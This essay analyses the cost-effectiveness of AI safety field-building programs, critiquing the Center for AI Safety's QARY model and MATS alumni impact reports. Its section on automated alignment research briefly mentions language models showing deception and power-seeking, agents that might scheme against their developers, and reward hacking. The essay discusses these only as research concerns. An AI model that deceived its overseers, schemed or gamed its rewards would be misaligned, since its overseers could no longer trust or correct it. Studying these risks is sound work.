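After the challenge, 2% of their research shifts to trojans. Half of that 2% was on trojans already, so only 1% of the total really changes, and the new average is

0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 0.1 ≈ 5.15

The gain of 0.1 is small, but the model applies it to every future year of research by everyone except the engineers, whose topics do not change. Without this gain, the challenge would be worth only the extra trojans research that contestants did during the contest. In the model, it makes no difference whether the 2% comes from everyone changing their research slightly or from a few people changing topic completely.

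The power aversion prize also shifts 2% of research, but to a topic with a relevance of 100, and its benefit is 19 times that of the Trojan challenge. The center attributes a factor of ten to the more relevant topic. The rest probably comes from what researchers were already working on. Half of the Trojan contestants' research was already on trojans, while few researchers would have been working on power aversion, so nearly the whole 2% is a real change.

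One reader looked for the corresponding assumption about the social in the published code. In the comments under *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, the reader reported that the social raises its guests' average relevance from 0.206 to 0.2574, an increase of about 25%, and found that surprising for a social. Most of the increase came from a line that adds 0.2 × 3 to (2/10) × 100, making 20.6. The code then divides by 400 guests:

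20.6 / 400 ≈ 0.05

The reader took this to mean that 103 guests had each gained 0.2, and asked where the number came from. But the center gives some topics a relevance of 100, so (2/10) × 100 could instead represent an expected one fifth of a person moving to such a topic. This would fit the center's description of its method, which multiplies the chance of working on each topic by that topic's relevance. If so, 97% of the social's value comes from an expected one fifth of a person changing topics.

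The reader also noticed a possible mistake in the code, which divides by 400 even though the attendance settings give a mean of about 312. If 20.6 is the total gain, dividing by 312 would raise the average gain and increase the social's score by 28%, to about 37,000.

The reader's larger objection was that the model credits the social with about 0.5 QARYs per guest. We can reproduce this figure from three numbers. Each guest counts as 2.2 scientists, the gain in relevance is 0.05, and a 60-year career is worth roughly 4.3 years after the last group of adjustments, nearly all of it because of the discount:

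2.2 × 0.05 × 4.3 ≈ 0.5

Half a research year still seems like a lot for an event where anyone who stayed five minutes counted as a guest. But under the center's weights, one professor who switched from a topic with a relevance of 0 to trojans for an entire career would be worth about 10 × 10 × 4.5 = 450 QARYs. A one-in-three chance of one such switch would account for all 150 of the social's QARYs. I would not rule that out with several dozen professors attending, although many of them presumably do relevant work already.

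The modelers did not answer these questions in the thread, but the reader ran the code and got results close to the published ones, with 150 QARYs for the social, 360 for the workshop and 21 for the challenge (published as 26).

Even if guests returned to their old topics after a year, the social would produce nearly 6,000 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 170 for funding the scientist directly. About a fifth of the social's benefit comes in that first year because of the steep discount.

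### Where the inputs come from

The center describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses." It took most of them from other people, who gave the questions "a short moment of thought." It then adjusted these guesses for consistency and to reconcile its staff's views with those of outside practitioners. It redefined some parameters after the practitioners had answered. The center thanks the practitioners in the acknowledgements but does not name them.

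Another reader asked how the center had estimated the number of "conversions" at the social and workshop. The modelers replied that they had asked people with direct experience of the programs which topics participants pursue before and after, and had weighted the answers by the center's judgments of relevance. The reader objected that this did not explain where those people had got their numbers or why they believed them. The reader thought the process might help the center turn its intuitions into decisions, but that others would learn little from it beyond what those intuitions were.

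This criticism seems right to me. The practitioners knew the programs well, but that does not mean they could tell whether 2% or 0.2% of contestants' later research had shifted, and they may have helped run the events they were judging. The modelers largely accept the point, calling theirs "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They would prefer to compare participants' research records before and after the program with those of a control population, and they say better methods might well produce values inconsistent with theirs.

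That comparison would be difficult for effects as small as the ones they assume. The challenge is supposed to raise the share of research on trojans from 50% to 51%. To detect a one-point difference by comparing two groups once (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level), researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. The challenge had about 210 contestants. Records from before the program would reduce the required number, but would bring it close to 210 only if researchers otherwise almost never changed topic. A study of one contest could therefore rule out a large effect, but it could hardly distinguish a one-point shift from none. In the model, most of the program's value depends on that shift.

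The center tested six less contentious inputs, including labor costs, the number of researchers on each entry and the share of senior people. It changed most of them by a factor of about 1.8 in each direction, and the gap in value between scientists and other researchers by a factor of about 3.2. The results for the workshop and challenge were "somewhat stable (on log scale)," which still allows them to change by a factor of about two.

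The estimate for the social was less stable. Its budget was about $5,200, of which $2,700 was fixed cost. The labor-cost test raises hours by a factor of 1.8 and wages by 1.3, or about 2.4 together. If the fixed cost is mostly labor, it rises to about $6,400, which exceeds the whole budget and leaves nothing to spend on guests. In practice, someone would add another thousand dollars to the budget. The result comes from holding a very small budget fixed and has little to do with whether socials are a good idea.

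### Relevance and the rankings

Relevance is a much larger source of disagreement. The model treats a certain move in relevance from 0 to 10 the same as a 1% chance of a move from 0 to 1,000, since both are worth 10 on average. People disagree by orders of magnitude about how relevant a topic is and about how often events change researchers' topics. The center acknowledges that two plausible views could therefore produce estimates more than 1,000 times apart.

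An error of that size would make the absolute figures useless, but it would not change the ranking if it affected every program equally. If all the assumed effects were ten times too large, each professional program would lose 90% of its benefit and the social would still rank first. The modelers defended the ranking in much this way when they replied to the reader who had asked about conversions. They said that the programs' effects on relevance differ by a factor of only about 2, while their costs per participant and average scientist-equivalence differ by factors of about 20 and 7, respectively.

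The reader replied that the ranking would certainly change if workshops produced 100 times as many conversions as socials, and that the factor of 2 was not obvious in advance. That factor is another practitioner's guess, and a somewhat strange one. The stage-by-stage results imply an average career-long gain in relevance of about 0.05 for the social, 0.07 for the workshop and 0.08 for the challenge. Someone who enters a technical contest or submits a paper to a workshop has engaged with the subject for much longer than a guest who spends ten minutes at a social, so I expect the effects to differ by more than 60%.

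The workshop would be as cost-effective as the social if its effect per person were about nine times larger than assumed and the social's effect stayed the same, which doesn't seem absurd. The challenge would need an effect 74 times larger. That is impossible if 2% of research shifts now, because a 50-fold increase would already bring that to 100%. The challenge could then match the social only if the social's effect were also much smaller than assumed.

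The assumed relevance of a program's research topic can by itself reverse a ranking. The Trojan challenge scores well below the workshop, and the power aversion prize scores three times as high as the workshop, although the two contests are nearly identical apart from their topics. A funder who thinks trojans and power aversion are equally relevant would see little difference between the contests.

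The advantage over funding a scientist directly is more robust for the social and the workshop than for the challenge. The social would still match direct funding if its benefit were 170 times smaller, and the workshop would if its benefit were 19 times smaller. The challenge is only 2.3 times as cost-effective as direct funding, and almost all of its inputs are uncertain by more than that.

### The research discount rate

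At the center's 20% annual discount, one research year now is worth 1 / 0.8⁸, or about 6, research years done eight years from now. A student starting the third year of an undergraduate degree would finish a PhD at about that time. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one research year now would be worth only 1 / 1.2⁸, or about 0.23, of a research year done eight years from now. The value of the same future work differs by a factor of about 26 between the two assumptions.

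Here is how the rate affects someone who starts research now compared with someone who starts in eight years. Both work until year 60 at constant productivity.

| Discount rate | Research years in year 8 worth one now | Career starting now | Career starting in year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 60 | 52 |
| 20% | 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 17 | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 256 | 1.4 | 0.006 |

The rate changes the results of the three professional programs but never their order, because all three affect research almost immediately. It does affect how student programs rank against professional ones. Undergraduate stipends score 18,000 before the last stage of the model and the Trojan challenge scores 5,500, but after that stage the stipends score 340 and the challenge is slightly ahead at 390.

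The center argues for a 20% rate because machine-learning subfields often grow exponentially at first. A researcher who joins two others can influence a field far more than one who joins 299 others. The center thinks mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. It also considers 30% plausible, and notes that an earlier arrival of advanced AI would support a higher rate.

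This argument applies to the early years of a field, but the model uses the same 20% discount rate for 60 years. At that rate, research done in 20 years is worth about 1% of research done now. A high discount rate may still apply after a field stops growing exponentially, but it needs another justification. A constant negative rate is also implausible over 60 years. If research gained 20% in value every year, a year of it in 2083 would be worth 56,000 years of it in 2023, which hardly anyone can believe. People who prefer later research probably mean that its value will rise for a while and then fall, which a constant rate cannot represent.

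Some people prefer later research because they think the most useful safety work requires more advanced models and better concepts. The center replied in 2023 that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, and that benchmarks would remain useful if the technology changed. It conceded that some research would become more relevant once AI agents were common, but still thought 20% or even 30% was justified.

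Three years later, there is some evidence for both positions. 80,000 Hours counted a few dozen people in the field in 2017. If there were 50, the field had grown about twentyfold by 2025. If the value of research is also inversely proportional to the number of people doing it, that growth implies a discount rate of about 31% a year, so 20% was too low for those years when considering only neglectedness.

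The tools have also improved a great deal. A researcher in 2026 can study deception in far more capable models and have AI agents run many of the experiments. The cost-effectiveness model gives research done in mid-2026 about half the weight of research done in mid-2023 (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so if better tools double what one person gets done in a year, they cancel the three years of discounting. AI agents also make it much harder to predict the value of a year of human research in the 2030s.

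### AI systems that do safety research

The center's model has no input for research by AI systems. That omission was minor until the summer of 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a problem to reduce in another model, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, checked its scores on public safety benchmarks and tried again.

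The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not improve the results. The human researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, according to the paper of the same name (2026), so they resemble the people fellowship organizers might hope to produce. The study came out of a fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program.

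The comparison favored the agents, because each human developed a single idea while the agents could make many attempts and keep whatever raised the scores. Humans with the same number of attempts would presumably have done better. The study also covers only problems that researchers can already measure, a qualification that appears in its title but not in the title of Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Even so, a fellow who would have contributed by testing training methods against existing benchmarks now competes with agents that cost very little.

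This affects the QARY because its reference topic is adversarial robustness, which includes resistance to jailbreaks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives jailbreak robustness as one example of work people could delegate to AI because anyone can check the score, although it adds that other kinds of adversarial robustness are harder to measure. If a human year on the reference topic loses value and a year on threat models does not, research on threat models will be worth more QARYs without having become more useful.

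Work that is hard to score could become more valuable. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI systems to automate experiments before conceptual research, since progress in conceptual research is harder to verify. In the meantime, he argues, work that complements automated experiments, such as deciding what to measure, becomes a higher priority. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) provides some support, reporting that humans still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also reports that current agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks, cases where a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. Human ideas did not help Chen and colleagues' agents, but those agents already had benchmarks to aim at, so the findings are compatible.

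People may also have to check the agents' work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a program in which each generation of agents helps humans align the next, and humans delegate more of the research each time. The plan works only if the first agents are not scheming against their developers. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated research is dangerous on tasks where human judgment is flawed and errors go unnoticed. A researcher who catches a serious error could be worth far more than the average scientist today if people can supervise thousands of agents, but may add nothing if the agents' work becomes too difficult for people to check.

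The value of a human research year a decade from now could therefore go either way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that AI systems have made such a year worthless, a 30% chance that it is worth what the center's model assumes, and a 10% chance that people are directing large numbers of agents and each person's work is worth *m* times as much. The expected value relative to the model's is

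0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × m

This exceeds 1 when *m* is greater than 7. A funder can think that AI will probably replace human safety researchers and still value future researchers more highly than the center did. But if agents can do most of the work, one more human may add little even in the good case, so *m* could be small.

Timing matters as much as the size of the effect. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). *AI #193* (thezvi) reports that Anthropic has told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A warning to investors describes a possibility rather than a forecast. Christiano also argues for slowing AI development,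 which would give students more time to become useful.

If human research stopped mattering ten years from now, a career starting today would keep about 89% of its value at the center's 20% discount rate, and a career starting in year 8 would keep 36%. If it stopped mattering after five years, the figures would be 67% and zero. In that five-year case, a workshop for working researchers would lose a third of its value, and a course for undergraduates who still need a PhD would lose nearly all of its value except the research they do along the way. The undergraduate course would be more cost-effective only if people directing and checking AI research in the mid-2030s were extremely valuable and there were too few of them among today's working researchers.

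## What the MATS impact reports show

MATS has been running since late 2021, so it can ask people what they did next, whereas the Center for AI Safety had to guess how its participants' careers would change. MATS has published surveys of its fellows, mentors and alumni. These surveys are much better evidence of where alumni went than of whether they would have gone there without MATS.

### The program and its size

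A MATS fellow spends about three months doing research with an established researcher. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the winter 2027 program takes 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and fellows should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 or 12 months. MATS has recently accepted about 80% of extension applicants.

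The program has grown a lot since most of the reports came out. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021. MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made 120 offers for summer 2026 (MATS, 2026). It also added a ten-week autumn program that year as it moved to three cohorts a year. If each cohort had 120 fellows, MATS would train 360 people a year, more than half its total to date.

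### The winter 2023–24 cohort

MATS published an evaluation of its fifth cohort, which began in January 2024. It accepted 63 of 429 applicants (15%) for ten weeks of research, and nearly all the fellows worked in Berkeley. MATS surveyed the fellows at the start and the end, and asked the mentors to assess them. The evaluation had no comparison group.

On average, fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the program 9.2 out of 10. They also rated their technical skills about 1.5 points higher (out of 10) at the end than at the start, and their knowledge of the field about 1.9 points higher. Some fellows' ratings fell, and MATS suggests that a few of them had discovered how much they didn't know. That explanation is sensible, but it means self-ratings can fall while fellows are learning. These ratings also don't show whether the program changed fellows' careers.

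The mentors' assessments are closer to what a funder wants to know. For each of 56 fellows, mentors marked the achievements they thought the fellow was likely to be capable of within a year, if the fellow wanted to:

| Achievement | Fellows | Share of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| First-author paper at a top conference | 43 | 77% |
| Job offer from an AI lab's safety team | 23 | 41% |
| Founding a new AI safety research organization | 9 | 16% |

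These are forecasts, and rather generous ones by design. A mentor could mark "job offer" for a fellow who never intended to apply, and several mentors could each think their own fellow capable of getting the same scarce job. The mentors were also not neutral, since they had chosen most of these fellows and worked with them for weeks. In later cohorts, MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in mentors' ratings, so a mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to rate them highly on everything.

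Even perfect forecasts would not measure the program's effect, because a fellow who could have gotten a lab job before arriving counts the same in this table as one who became employable during the ten weeks.

Only one real outcome in the evaluation depends on an outside judge. Forty-two fellows applied for money to continue their research from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk and similar problems, and 30 received it. This is decent evidence that their projects were promising, though the fellows were well prepared to apply. MATS had designed a compulsory assignment around the fund's application form, and one of the fund's grantmakers had run a workshop for them.

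### What fellows would have done that winter

At the start of the program, MATS asked fellows to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…" The most common answers were:

| Alternative for the winter | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| Working at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
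| Taking classes | 13% |

MATS told fellows to choose the category that fit best, but wrote in its summary that they could give several answers. If each fellow chose one, 37% expected to spend the winter on alignment research anyway, and the remaining 29% chose an answer that is not in the table. The 37% may be slightly low, because one fellow would have joined the Astra Fellowship, another AI safety research program in Berkeley.

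The answers help estimate how much research time the program added while it was running. If 63% of the 63 fellows would otherwise have done no alignment research, then MATS added about 40 people for ten weeks each, or about eight person-years. The real figure is lower if some of the 29% would have done safety research elsewhere, or if mentors did less of their own research as a result. This calculation leaves out that the other fellows presumably did better research than they would have alone.

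The answers are much weaker evidence about careers than about that winter. Someone who would have spent the winter in a software job might have moved into AI safety a year later, and someone doing unpaid research alone might have run out of savings and taken a software job. To see how much this matters, suppose that 75 of every 100 fellows end up in the field, roughly the placement share that MATS now reports. Of the 100, 37 would have done alignment research that winter without MATS.

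| Would have entered eventually, of the 37 | Would have entered eventually, of the 63 | Total entering anyway | Additional researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 80% | 30% | 49 | 26 |
| 100% | 60% | 75 | 0 |

The percentages in the first two columns are invented, but all three rows fit the survey answers equally well. In the last row, most of the people with other plans for the winter would have joined the field without MATS. This is plausible because they had all just won places on a competitive AI safety fellowship, so they were clearly interested. Even then, MATS could have sped up their entry or made them better researchers.

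Fellows may also misjudge what they would have done that winter without the program. One thought they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI lab, then added that this might not have been realistic. Fellows who overestimate their alternatives make the program look less important than it was. Gratitude for their place may lead others to underestimate their alternatives, which makes the program look more important than it was.

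One mentor wrote that if they had not been a mentor, two fewer people would probably have done a fellowship of this kind, but not necessarily the two they mentored. At least one of those two also had an offer from another mentor. When a program shrinks, the strongest fellows often keep their places and weaker ones lose theirs, so asking fellows what they would have done without MATS does not measure the effect of running a smaller MATS.

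### The spring 2024 extension

Of the 63 fellows in the winter cohort, 50 applied to continue and 36 did so from April to July 2024. MATS reports that about 75% of them finished and published their research in some form, such as a conference paper, a blog post or code. MATS also followed up on their careers about five months later.

Sixteen of the 36 people, mostly those who had worked in London, answered a survey at the end of the extension, and 18 answered the later survey or gave interviews. The career percentages that MATS gives for the cohort fit a group of 18 exactly, so they describe only half of it. Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some related work, and three (17%) had no job.

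Some of the figures also conflict. In its summary, MATS puts 6% of people at technical safety organizations, but later it puts about 17% at "established orgs". The larger figure is probably the right one for organizations of all kinds, because it makes the total come to 18:

| Situation about five months later | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| PhD | 4 |
| Established organization | 3 |
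| No job | 3 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 |
| Co-founder of a new safety organization | 1 |

The publication figures have a similar problem. MATS first gives 57% as the share of published work that a conference accepted, and then as the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. The first definition would mean about 43% of the cohort, or about five fewer people than the second. The stated follow-up time also varies between three and five months. It was about four and a half months, since the extension ended on July 25 and the data are from early December.

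With 18 people missing from the results, the share working full time on safety could be anywhere from 31% (if none of them were) to 81% (if all of them were), though it is unlikely to be at either end. MATS says the results matched what its staff had heard informally. That is some reassurance, but staff are also more likely to hear from alumni who stayed in the field.

The 75% publication figure holds up better. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a record of alumni publications instead of a survey, and it covers 25 people whose last involvement with MATS was this extension. By 2026, 19 of them (76%) had at least one publication. The record also allows a comparison with fellows who did only the main program:

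| Cohort | Published, main program only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Fellows who did the extension published more often in every cohort, as one would expect from people with several more months to finish a paper. But MATS selected them for their research plans and their mentors' endorsements, so some of the gap would exist even if the extension did nothing, and the data can't show how much.

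An early follow-up can understate how much a cohort will publish. In the same record, only 12 of 87 fellows (14%) in the next cohort had published anything, because they had had about six months to do so. MATS therefore warns against comparing raw rates between cohorts.

### Forecasts and early outcomes

The extension follow-up is also an early, imperfect check on the mentors' forecasts. Mentors thought 41% of the cohort could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. Most of the extension fellows hoped to join a leading AI lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. One person did join such a lab, in a technical job outside safety.

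This is weak evidence against the forecasts. Fellows who got lab jobs straight after the main program didn't need an extension, so the extension group probably underrepresents the successes. Data are also missing for half of that group, and the year covered by the mentors' forecasts still had about three months left.

Four and a half months is also a short time in a research career. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in the same winter cohort, now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS. A survey in December 2024 would have been too early to record that kind of result, or to record anyone who gave up on AI safety in 2025.

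MATS partly blamed itself for the three people without jobs, and planned more career coaching. It also blamed a shortage of safety jobs relative to the number of people who want them. Coaching may help a fellow get one of those jobs, but the share of fellows who find jobs doesn't measure whether they displaced other candidates.

### The 2024 alumni survey

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, who had finished in summer 2023 or earlier. Seventy-two people answered, a response rate of 46%. Of those who answered, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently.

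Together, these make up 78% of respondents. The true share would be 36% if none of the people who didn't answer were in the field, 63% if half were, and 90% if all were. People who had left the field had less reason to fill in a survey about their alignment careers, so the true share was probably below 78%, though the survey doesn't show how far below.

The 29% figure for independent research is hard to interpret because some independent researchers have a grant and a clear agenda, while others are looking for a job. One alumnus had spent years applying for safety positions and found short-term grants too stressful. Another described their current work as a project at AI Safety Camp, which is itself a training program, so it seems premature to count that person as a successful placement.

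Unlike the winter survey, this one included direct questions about the effect of MATS on alumni's publications and job applications, though not on their choice of career. MATS reports that 78% (a different figure from the 78% above) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of respondents had published anything, so this must be a percentage of fewer than the full 72. If it is a percentage of the 49 or so who had published, it represents about 38 people.

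"Possibly" is also a very weak claim, since an alumnus who thought there was a 20% chance that the paper would never have existed without MATS could honestly choose it. Combining it with "probably" makes it impossible to estimate how many papers were due to MATS. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which many people write without a fellowship. Other respondents said MATS brought their publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

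The questions about jobs have the same limitation. Among alumni who got past the first round of interviews for a job, only 8% said that MATS had not contributed to their progress. Others said it had improved their skills or given them something to show employers. But MATS can help someone's job application without being the reason they work in AI safety, and the report gives no figure for how many alumni would have entered the field without it.

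MATS also asked whether it had made anything worse. One respondent said the program had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but wasn't confident that this was a good thing. The first answer lowers the count of additional researchers and the second raises it, regardless of how valuable the second person's research is.

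A correction to the report shows how much a few people can change the results of a small survey. MATS originally reported that 7% of respondents worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). It later lowered the figure to 1.4%, which reduced the count from five people to one. Two of the five had not completed the program in the relevant period, and two more had answered after the cutoff date. MATS added that some alumni on safety teams at AI companies had chosen both "alignment" and "capabilities", so the categories were not clearly separate.

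### The headline figures

MATS advertises percentages for its alumni on its website and in its calls for applications. In the 2025 call that gave the 80% figure for pre-2025 graduates, MATS also reported that 10% of them had co-founded active start-ups in AI safety or security. In the call for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows and gave about the same two percentages for "alumni", without the cutoff date. It later described the 10% as founders of "AI safety organizations or research teams", which is broader than start-ups. Instead of the 80% figure, MATS now gives the 75% figure for pre-2026 alumni mentioned earlier.

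The cutoff date matters when a program is growing. It reasonably excludes people who have just finished and may still be looking for work, but it also means that multiplying 80% by 446 would not show that MATS had put 357 people into the field.

The fall from 80% to 75% could mean that older alumni have left the field, that newer ones are having more trouble finding jobs, or that MATS has changed what it counts. If two thirds of the pre-2026 alumni graduated before 2025 and 80% of them are still in the field, then only 65% of the 2025 graduates would have to be in the field for the overall share to be 75%. That would be worth knowing because MATS plans to keep expanding, but it does not publish the share for each year.

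It also does not define "working in AI alignment, transparency, and security", and the definition can change the placement share a lot. For the same 18 people in the extension follow-up, at the same point in time, the share is 22% if only those at established organizations or their own start-up count, 61% if everyone who worked full time on safety counts, and 83% if those who did some related work count too.

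The placement share may also include people whom MATS is still supporting. A fellow who started in summer 2025 and then took a 12-month extension could have been doing MATS-funded research well into 2026, and MATS does not explain whether it counts such fellows as alumni working in the field.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticizes programs for putting their strongest numbers in their weakest documents, such as recruitment posts. MATS's 80% fits this pattern, although it is only slightly higher than the 78% in its survey report. The bigger problem is that MATS doesn't explain how it got the 80%. In 2024, MATS said that it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, since this is usually public. It would help if MATS said whether its headline figures come from that research. If they do, they avoid the low response rates of the surveys and are probably the best estimates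 of *p*₁ that MATS has.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is no more representative. MATS got 123 responses from alumni of its first eight cohorts, which would be a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows it counted around the end of that year. MATS describes the survey as opt-in and heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. The recommendation in the wider analysis to treat the results as an upper bound seems right.

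### Committed applicants and a few very successful alumni

MATS selects people who are likely to work in AI safety. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, it told applicants that the ideal candidate had done postgraduate-level research, wanted a career in AI safety and knew as much about the field as someone who had completed an alignment course. It also encouraged people who did not meet all these criteria to apply, and today it does not require experience in the field. But it has become more selective, accepting about 5% of applicants in summer 2026, down from 15% in winter 2023–24.

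This is a sensible way to choose fellows, but it makes it hard to tell how much the program affected their later careers. If MATS had selected the same people and then canceled the program, many of them would surely have entered AI safety anyway.

The share of alumni who stay in the field may also be the wrong measure. After the summer 2023 program, MATS commented that it was plausible that the top one to five fellows account for most of the impact. In that case, whether those few people needed MATS matters much more than whether 75% or 80% of alumni stay in the field. Surveys are poor at finding this out because they can easily miss some of those people. If three of the 36 extension fellows will produce most of the value, a random half of the group has only an 11% chance of including all three.

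For these alumni, individual histories are more useful than percentages, and those who have described theirs differ in what they credit to MATS. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the safety organization he runs, almost certainly would not exist without the program. Other programs may also deserve credit for it. Jesse Hoogland, who leads the research organization Timaeus, calls MATS the turning point in his career. But he thinks that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, and that MATS accelerated it by more than a year. That speed-up is valuable if the agenda is good.

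MATS also quotes Thomas Larsen, now at the AI Futures Project, as saying he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise. His alternative was to study a mathematical approach to alignment on his own, without a view on which problems were important. So he was probably entering the field already, and MATS mainly changed how quickly he learned and what he worked on. These changes would affect an estimate in QARYs but not a count of additional researchers.

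All three are success stories that MATS uses to advertise the program. The founders also have to judge what would have happened without MATS, just as the fellows had to judge how they would otherwise have spent the winter. The founders are probably better placed to judge than anyone else, but their judgments may still be unreliable.

Some of the program's benefits don't depend on the fellows' careers, so placement rates don't measure them. One mentor in the winter cohort estimated that the experience put them three to six months ahead in learning to supervise researchers, and thought this was more important than their fellows' research.

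None of these reports gives a cost per additional researcher. MATS is working on an updated impact analysis, and could easily include its budget.

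## From program budgets to dollars per researcher

MATS's published figures allow a rough calculation of its cost per additional researcher. In a fundraising appeal for the 2026 programs, Kidd wrote that each additional fellow costs $40,800 and that 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety. MATS does not publish the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway, so the shares below are assumptions and the results only illustrate the method.

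### A worked example

At $40,800 each, 100 additional fellows cost $4.08 million. If 80 of them go on to work in AI safety, MATS has spent $51,000 per alumnus in the field. If 60 of the 100 would have entered anyway, only 20 are additional researchers, and each one cost $204,000.

| Fellows who would have entered anyway | Additional researchers per 100 fellows | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
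| 0% | 80 | $51,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $102,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $204,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $408,000 |

The $40,800 cost is for fellows MATS hoped to add in 2026, but the 80% placement share is for people who graduated before 2025, when the program was smaller and the job market was different. The extra fellows may also do better or worse than the average graduate.

Small differences in the placement share change the cost per additional researcher a lot. With the 75% that MATS now reports for pre-2026 alumni, and still assuming 60% would have entered anyway, an additional researcher costs $272,000 instead of $204,000. If 70% would have entered anyway, the cost rises to $816,000.

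It is also unclear what the $40,800 covers. The $19,200 stipend and the computing budget for winter 2027 together exceed it. Costs may have risen, or fellows may leave much of their computing budget unspent. But if the $40,800 excluded a stipend of that size, the full cost would be $60,000 per fellow, or $300,000 per additional researcher under the 60% assumption.

### Converting researchers to research years

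At a 20% annual discount, a career that starts now and never ends is worth

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

present-day years. If 10% of researchers also leave the field each year, each year counts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the one before, and the total falls to

1 / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.6

At $204,000 per additional researcher, a research year therefore costs about $57,000, and $1 million pays for 17.5 research years. The Center for AI Safety's model discounts work continuously instead of once a year, so an endless career counts as just under 4.5 years. When departures from the field are included, continuous discounting gives about 3.0 years per researcher and 15 research years per $1 million. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about who would have entered the field anyway.

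The figure of 17.5 is only coincidentally close to the 19 QARYs per $1 million for MLSS, the undergraduate course in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. The MATS calculation leaves out the center's quality weights, so it treats each additional researcher as an average research scientist at peak productivity, working on something as relevant as adversarial robustness from the day the program ends.

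With the center's weights, the same $1 million would produce 1.75 QARYs if the additional researchers all became engineers, with a scientist-equivalence of 0.1, and 175 if they all became scientists working on trojans, with a relevance of 10. Neither assumption is realistic for a whole cohort, but the hundredfold range shows why the unweighted figure can't go in the center's tables.

The calculation also gives MATS no credit for the 60 fellows who would have entered the field anyway, although the center's model would count any improvement in what they work on. In the comments under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Kidd wrote that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't aim for every placement to be counterfactual. If the program brings those 60 people into the field six months early, that adds about 30 research years to the 71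 from the 20 additional researchers, and the cost falls from $57,000 to about $40,000 per research year.

### Costs that other people pay

A program's budget can leave out large expenses that someone else pays. In winter 2023–24, MATS covered housing, offices, travel and computing, but AI Safety Support provided the stipends. Each stipend was $30 an hour for 40 hours a week, which came to $12,000 per fellow over ten weeks, or about $756,000 if all 63 fellows received the full amount. Dividing MATS's own spending by 63 would leave the stipends out of the cost per fellow.

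Other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, can also pay for the extension. Holton and Yagudin, who assessed AI Safety Camp for Arb Research, calculated that the fund's grants for people building research skills averaged $53,000 a year. At that rate, a six-month extension costs $26,500. If every fellow took one and the $40,800 didn't already include it, the cost per additional researcher would rise from $204,000 to about $337,000. If the placement share is measured among people who did the extension, the cost should include the extension too.

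Later salaries are a larger expense. Holton and Yagudin estimate that supporting a researcher through the same fund costs about $80,000 a year. If a university or company pays the salary, a charitable funder pays nothing for the research after training. If the same funder pays, and discounts future salaries at the same rate as future research, each research year costs $137,000, of which $57,000 is for recruitment and $80,000 is for the work. Holton and Yagudin add that producing more researchers will not advance the field if it is limited by funding.

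### The price of mentor time

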